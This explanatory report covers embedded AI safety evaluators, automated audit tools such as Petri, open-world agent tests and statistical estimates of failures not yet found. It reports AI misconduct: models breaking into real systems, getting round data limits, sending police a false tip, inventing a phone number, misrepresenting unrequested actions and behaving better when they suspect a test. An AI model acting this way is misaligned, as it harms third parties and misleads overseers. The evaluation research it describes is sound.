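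Developers can also exchange tests. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models (described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users wanted help with misuse. It also found that models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree. An exchange like this takes little extra work because both sets of tests already exist, but it can't reveal a risk that neither company tests for.

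#### The commitments of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported.

The first arrangements differ greatly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work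 laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, again relaying TechCrunch, describes this as the highest of three access levels.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) examines the restrictions.

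| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can ask METR to remove some kinds of information but can't block publication |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
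| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

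Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

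Her point about employees matters because staff at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble before both the GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If he is right, assessors may learn less from interviews than the written terms suggest.

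Even so, the arrangements give outsiders much more than a few days with a finished model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls OpenAI's partners credible and welcomes the work, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests, which makes its project especially relevant to coverage.

All four projects at OpenAI concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a similar focus, covering alignment, control and the use of AI to speed up AI research. This was a reasonable focus to start with after the summer's incidents. But the four projects add little on privacy, bias, electricity use or labour conditions. Reuel and colleagues found that developers publish little information on these subjects. Embedded evaluators could check electricity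 and labour figures that outsiders can't measure, so a fifth project on these subjects might add more new information than another on alignment.

#### Do outside findings change anything?

The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible danger under developers' own safety frameworks.

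The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks and looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The true share of findings that led to action is probably higher than 14%, though outsiders can't tell how much higher, because the study counted a response only if the company described it publicly and attributed it to the finding. A company might fix a problem quietly, or fix it before the report appears and never mention the evaluator.

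The distinction matters when evaluators choose what to test, because a result that changes no decision has no value in the earlier calculation. In the 2% case, a test was worth 14.05 if the developer always added safeguards after an alarm. If the developer acted on only 14% of alarms, the test would be worth about 2. An evaluator with a fixed budget might therefore do more good by testing for a smaller risk at a company that has promised to respond than for a larger one at a company that hasn't. Even without such a promise, a test can be useful, because published results can help customers and regulators make their own decisions.

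Contracts and policies partly explain weak responses to evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw from publication, can reduce an unfavourable report to a statement that a review took place. METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied confidential information but had no right to approve the text. The published version still lacked some supporting material, and METR didn't mark every omission. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that companies' frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. An evaluator may then not know who is supposed to act on a finding.

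*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a more formal process. After an adverse finding, the company would document what it did and why, and send this to the evaluator and an oversight body. The evaluator would then retest in proportion to the problem and check that the fix had not broken something else. Businesses that use the model would receive the findings relevant to their own use, without the developer's trade secrets. Evaluators would also share anonymous information about recurring failures, which would help a company decide how to divide its testing budget by showing which failures keep appearing elsewhere.

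## How can testers find risks that are not on their list?

An organisation can divide its testing budget only among risks that somebody has already named. Most benchmarks also test only for named risks, and just two of the 210 in one review look for behaviour nobody expected. To find other risks, testers can have a model invent new tasks, give an agent a long job in the real world, study how people use a system, or bring in testers with different experience. With any of these methods, someone still has to notice that a result matters.

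### Having one model set tasks for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Their program repeats a loop:

1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and shows the scientist a random sample.
2. The scientist writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks its work and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
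3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the new family unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. Some failures were surprisingly basic. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but did not replace "dog".

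When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, the program found 2,873 task families in 46 groups. Many were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. The results therefore depend on which model is the scientist, and Lu and colleagues suggest using several.

A language model scored the open-ended tasks, so the researchers asked people recruited online to check a set of tasks and answers. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the model's "correct" marks that people agreed with and the share of people's "correct" marks that the model matched. The model marked slightly too many answers correct and agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would matter most.

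One success the paper highlights looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. As written, the front view implies a height of 7 units and the side view a height of 5, so no object fits both. The paper presents GPT-4o's answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but the answer contradicts itself by describing a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5.

The method's main limitation is that it used single text messages and looked mostly at skills. This version of the program would have no way to find a chatbot that slowly encourages a delusion over fifty messages, because that behaviour builds up across a conversation and isn't a lack of skill.

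### Automated audits of behaviour

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that looks for bad behaviour in longer conversations. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario in ordinary language. One seed describes a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. An auditor model plays the patient, responds to the tested model's replies and simulates any tools needed, such as files or email. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

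A judge model then scores each transcript, by default on 36 dimensions. Some are specific, such as deceiving the user, and others are deliberately vague, such as "needs attention". The vague ones may catch behaviour that nobody thought to list. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing methods, used them this way on models with hidden behaviours. It ran 106 Petri scenarios three times on each model, ranked the roughly 318 transcripts by how "concerning" and "bizarre" they were, and gave the top 50 to an investigating agent.

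Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors ran every seed on each model and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. In the most distinctive finding, Grok 4 would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when the user asked. A test that scored only the action would have missed the misrepresentation.

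Models may behave better when they notice they are being tested. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together these changes made Claude models less often say they were in a test, with a median reduction of 47.3%. But the temptations were also harder to spot in the more realistic scenarios, and some models seem to have overlooked them. A lower score for taking unrequested action can therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it never saw the opportunity.

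In May 2026 Anthropic handed its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic announced version 3.0 at the same time, with changes to the software but no new comparison of models. An add-on called Dish, which Meridian Labs built with the UK's AI Security Institute, runs the audit inside the real product's software, with its real instructions and tools, so the model has fewer signs of a test to notice.

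Audit results can also change with small differences in method. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether Petri's auditor does better with extra material. Giving the auditor a real codebase sometimes made it bring out less bad behaviour, and giving it transcripts of the model's past behaviour had no convincing benefit. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes a case where Petri's results and Anthropic's own measurements differed on whether a new model mentioned tests more often than earlier ones. Audits seem more useful for finding transcripts that a person should read than for ranking models with similar scores.

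### Long tasks in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a crashed program. Researchers then read the agent's records closely, rather than reporting a single score as a benchmark would.

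Their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), began by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, and the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time, and told the agent that it was in an evaluation.

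The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Without being prompted, it eventually found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. Setup took another eight hours of staff time and $50, and the researchers also had to read the records.

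In the records, the team found behaviour that it had not set out to test. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only that Apple accepted the app. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

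A single success shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it will happen. An agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts may still succeed on its first. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that such tests can't rank models reliably and that reviewers may miss things in very long records. Researchers still choose the task, which limits the risks they can find. Publishing an app could reveal that the agent would invent a phone number, but not that it would mishandle a conversation about suicide.

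### Learning from real use

Testers may find the most unexpected risks in records their company already has. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports a fourth case, from January, that came to light only in September.

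A wider review then covered other evaluations and the company's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting real forms and getting round restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September. The police had marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but a more convincing tip could have misled an investigation long before Anthropic knew about it.

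These reviews changed Anthropic's view in a way that its automated audit had not. In July Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on that audit. By September it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two judgements are compatible because the audit compares models in simulated scenarios, while the incidents happened in real settings that someone had set up wrongly.

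A company can also study customers' conversations without having staff read them. A program removes personal details, summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and shows staff only the groups above a minimum size. The minimum protects people's privacy but hides whatever is new and rare. If a company analyses a million conversations and shows staff only groups of 500 or more, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will form a group of about 100 and stay hidden. The company could partly solve this by having a program flag worrying conversations individually, but the program would need criteria for what counts as worrying.

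Staged release lets a limited group use a model before everyone else. For example, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity firms so that they could fix flaws in important software, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos*. Those firms were well placed to discover what the model could do to a computer network but unlikely to discover what it might say to a lonely teenager. A company should therefore choose first users who are likely to discover the harms it is most unsure about.

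Incident databases collect reports of AI failures from many companies. Gaikwad cites research showing that they rely mostly on English-language news and so miss many harms to marginalised or remote groups. Developers can't fix harms that nobody reports, however fast they respond to other reports. He accepts that feedback from use has helped. In late 2023, researchers got unsafe answers from GPT-4 in 79% of attempts by using languages other than English, compared with 9.3% in his own experiment. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the difference is weak evidence of progress.

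### Do different people find different failures?

The evidence, much of it indirect, suggests that testers' backgrounds affect which risks they find. Gaikwad cites STAR, a 2024 framework by Weidinger and colleagues, which links some of what red-teamers miss to who they are, because people tend to catch the failures their background has taught them to expect. He also cites UbuntuGuard, a set of tests based on questions from 155 African specialists. Its results suggest that tests centred on English make models look safer in other languages than they are.

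Another of his examples shows why a harm missing from the list can be hard to notice. In a controlled study, 118 people in India and the United States wrote with the help of an AI assistant, which pushed their writing towards Western styles and helped the Americans more. The harm appeared only when researchers compared the two groups, so nobody would have found it by reading a single answer.

One automated method found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in single English prompts. Language may not explain the whole increase, because the comparison also changes the length, and conversations can be riskier in any language. The result also shows that a program can find failures in other languages once someone tells it to test them.

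None of these studies directly measures how many new kinds of harm a varied group finds compared with a uniform group of the same size. To measure that, researchers could give both groups the same model and the same number of hours, then have reviewers sort the failures without knowing who found them. There is even less evidence on professions than on languages. A nurse would probably spot bad advice about a drip faster than a programmer would, but a company that pays for nurses should check whether they find problems that its existing testers miss.

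### Can automation discover a missing category?

Lu and colleagues present their method as a way to find "unknown unknowns". Gaikwad argues that searching a list of harms cannot reveal what the list leaves out. He says people usually notice a missing category because they know a place or situation where that harm occurs. He adds that automated codebreaking improved for decades without producing the timing attacks that researchers with other backgrounds discovered.

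Part of the disagreement comes from what each means by automation. Gaikwad means programs that vary prompts to trigger harms on a fixed list. Lu and colleagues gave their scientist model no such list, and the 25 groups of tasks emerged from what it wrote. A program can therefore produce categories that nobody gave it. But categories of puzzle are easier to discover than categories of harm, because a judge only has to decide whether a puzzle's answer is right, whereas recognising a new harm means noticing that something is wrong even though the model may have followed every instruction correctly.

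There is some evidence that programs can help testers find risks that are not on their list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that when Perez and colleagues had language models write the tests, this revealed failures that nobody had predicted. Petri also found odd behaviour within a known category. When researchers placed models inside fictional companies, some models tried to report their employers to outsiders for explicitly harmless things, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri produced the transcripts, but people read them, suspected a pattern and designed further experiments to investigate it.

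In October 2025 Anthropic said that models were good at turning one scenario into many but not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may now be better at inventing them. Gaikwad's strongest claim, that automation can't find a missing category, probably goes too far. The evidence better fits his weaker claim, that automation seldom finds one when the people who wrote the list also supply its instructions and its judge.

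Gaikwad says he would change his mind if a program restricted to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as testers from those cultures do. Testers could also remove several known harms from a program's instructions and count how many it rediscovers. This would overstate the program's ability, because its training data probably included descriptions of those harms. Incidents that happened after its training ended, such as the false tip to the police, would make a fairer test.

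### Estimating what remains unseen

Testers can use the failures they have found to estimate how many they haven't. Suppose a team reviews 2,000 conversations and 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and based partly on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives

chance that the next conversation shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n = 12/2,000 = 0.6%

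where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of conversations.

This works because each conversation can be treated as the one not yet read. Its failure would be new to someone who had read the other 1,999 only if that kind of failure appeared nowhere else, assuming that no conversation shows more than one kind. This is true of 12 of the 2,000 conversations, so 0.6% of them would have been a surprise.

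The estimate is rough. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice (f₂ = 5), a common approximation for the 95% range, (f₁ ± 1.96√(f₁ + 2f₂))/n, gives about 0.1% to 1.1%. At a million conversations a day, 0.6% means about 6,000 with kinds of failure the team has never seen. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, f₁²/(2f₂), estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds, here about 14.

These formulas assume that the conversations are a random sample of the use the team cares about, that one conversation doesn't affect another, and that the next conversation will come from the same mixture. The mixture changes when there is a new model, a new tool or a new group of users, or when the team moves from test conversations to real ones.

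The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures. Suppose each of the 12 failures is a wrong dose for a different drug. If reviewers count them as 12 kinds, the estimate is 0.6%, but if they count them all as "wrong dose", one kind has appeared 12 times and the estimate falls to zero. The team should therefore decide how finely to sort failures before it starts reading. The count will still miss any harm that reviewers don't recognise.

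Rare harms cause a different problem, because a small sample will probably contain none of them.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that it appears in 2,000 conversations | Cases per day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1 |

The 0.6% estimate covers all unseen failures together, from spelling mistakes to help with a pathogen. A team could lower it to 0.1% by reading more conversations and still know almost nothing about a catastrophe that happens once in a million conversations.

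The method fails more completely when models or attackers behave strategically. If a model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching, a sample of test conversations will show none of these failures, even if they are common in use. An attacker who has found a weakness will also use it repeatedly, so how often it appeared in the past is a poor guide to how often it will appear in future. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar concerns among its limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

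Two teams working separately can use the overlap in their findings to get another estimate of how many kinds of failure remain unfound. If one finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the teams search independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. Another 30 kinds that neither team would think to look for would not change the estimate. A company therefore has a reason to choose teams with different backgrounds, since teams that think alike will find many of the same failures and conclude that they have found nearly everything.

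### Turning a discovery into a standing test

The example of the agent that invented a phone number comes from a single run. To turn it into a test for every new model, a developer has to define the failure. A more useful description than "invents phone numbers" or "is dishonest" is that the agent makes up a required fact when it could have asked for it. The first is probably too narrow, because the same agent might invent an address or a tax number, and the second is too broad to guide anyone.

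The developer then builds scenarios around that description. Anthropic advises Petri users to draft rough seeds and try them on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily. If even those never show the behaviour, the seed may not create a real incentive to misbehave. Researchers then read the transcripts and fix whatever the auditor got wrong. Models can help write variants of a scenario, such as a visa application, a school form and an insurance claim, in several languages.

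The set also needs cases where filling in the form is right, so that needless refusals count as failures. The forms should be on copies of websites that have no connection to the real sites. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a practice government form failed to open, and the model went to the real site and submitted the form there.

Next, the developer decides how many times to run the test. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, 59 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Finding out whether a new model is better than the last one takes many more runs. Petri 3.0 can pass a behaviour on to Bloom, a companion tool that examines a single behaviour in much greater depth.

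People outside the company need a way to contribute too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends a portal where anyone can submit a failure, someone checks it, and the next numbered version of the benchmark includes it and credits the person who found it. Version numbers matter because a score on 111 scenarios can't be compared directly with a score on 181. Petri already accepts new seeds through its public code repository, but a nurse in Lagos is more likely to use a simple form in her own language.

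Once a test is public, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. To check for this, a developer can keep some scenarios private and compare a model's results on the public and private sets. If a new model asks for the missing phone number in every public scenario but invents a tax number in the private ones, it has learned the public test but still makes up missing details.
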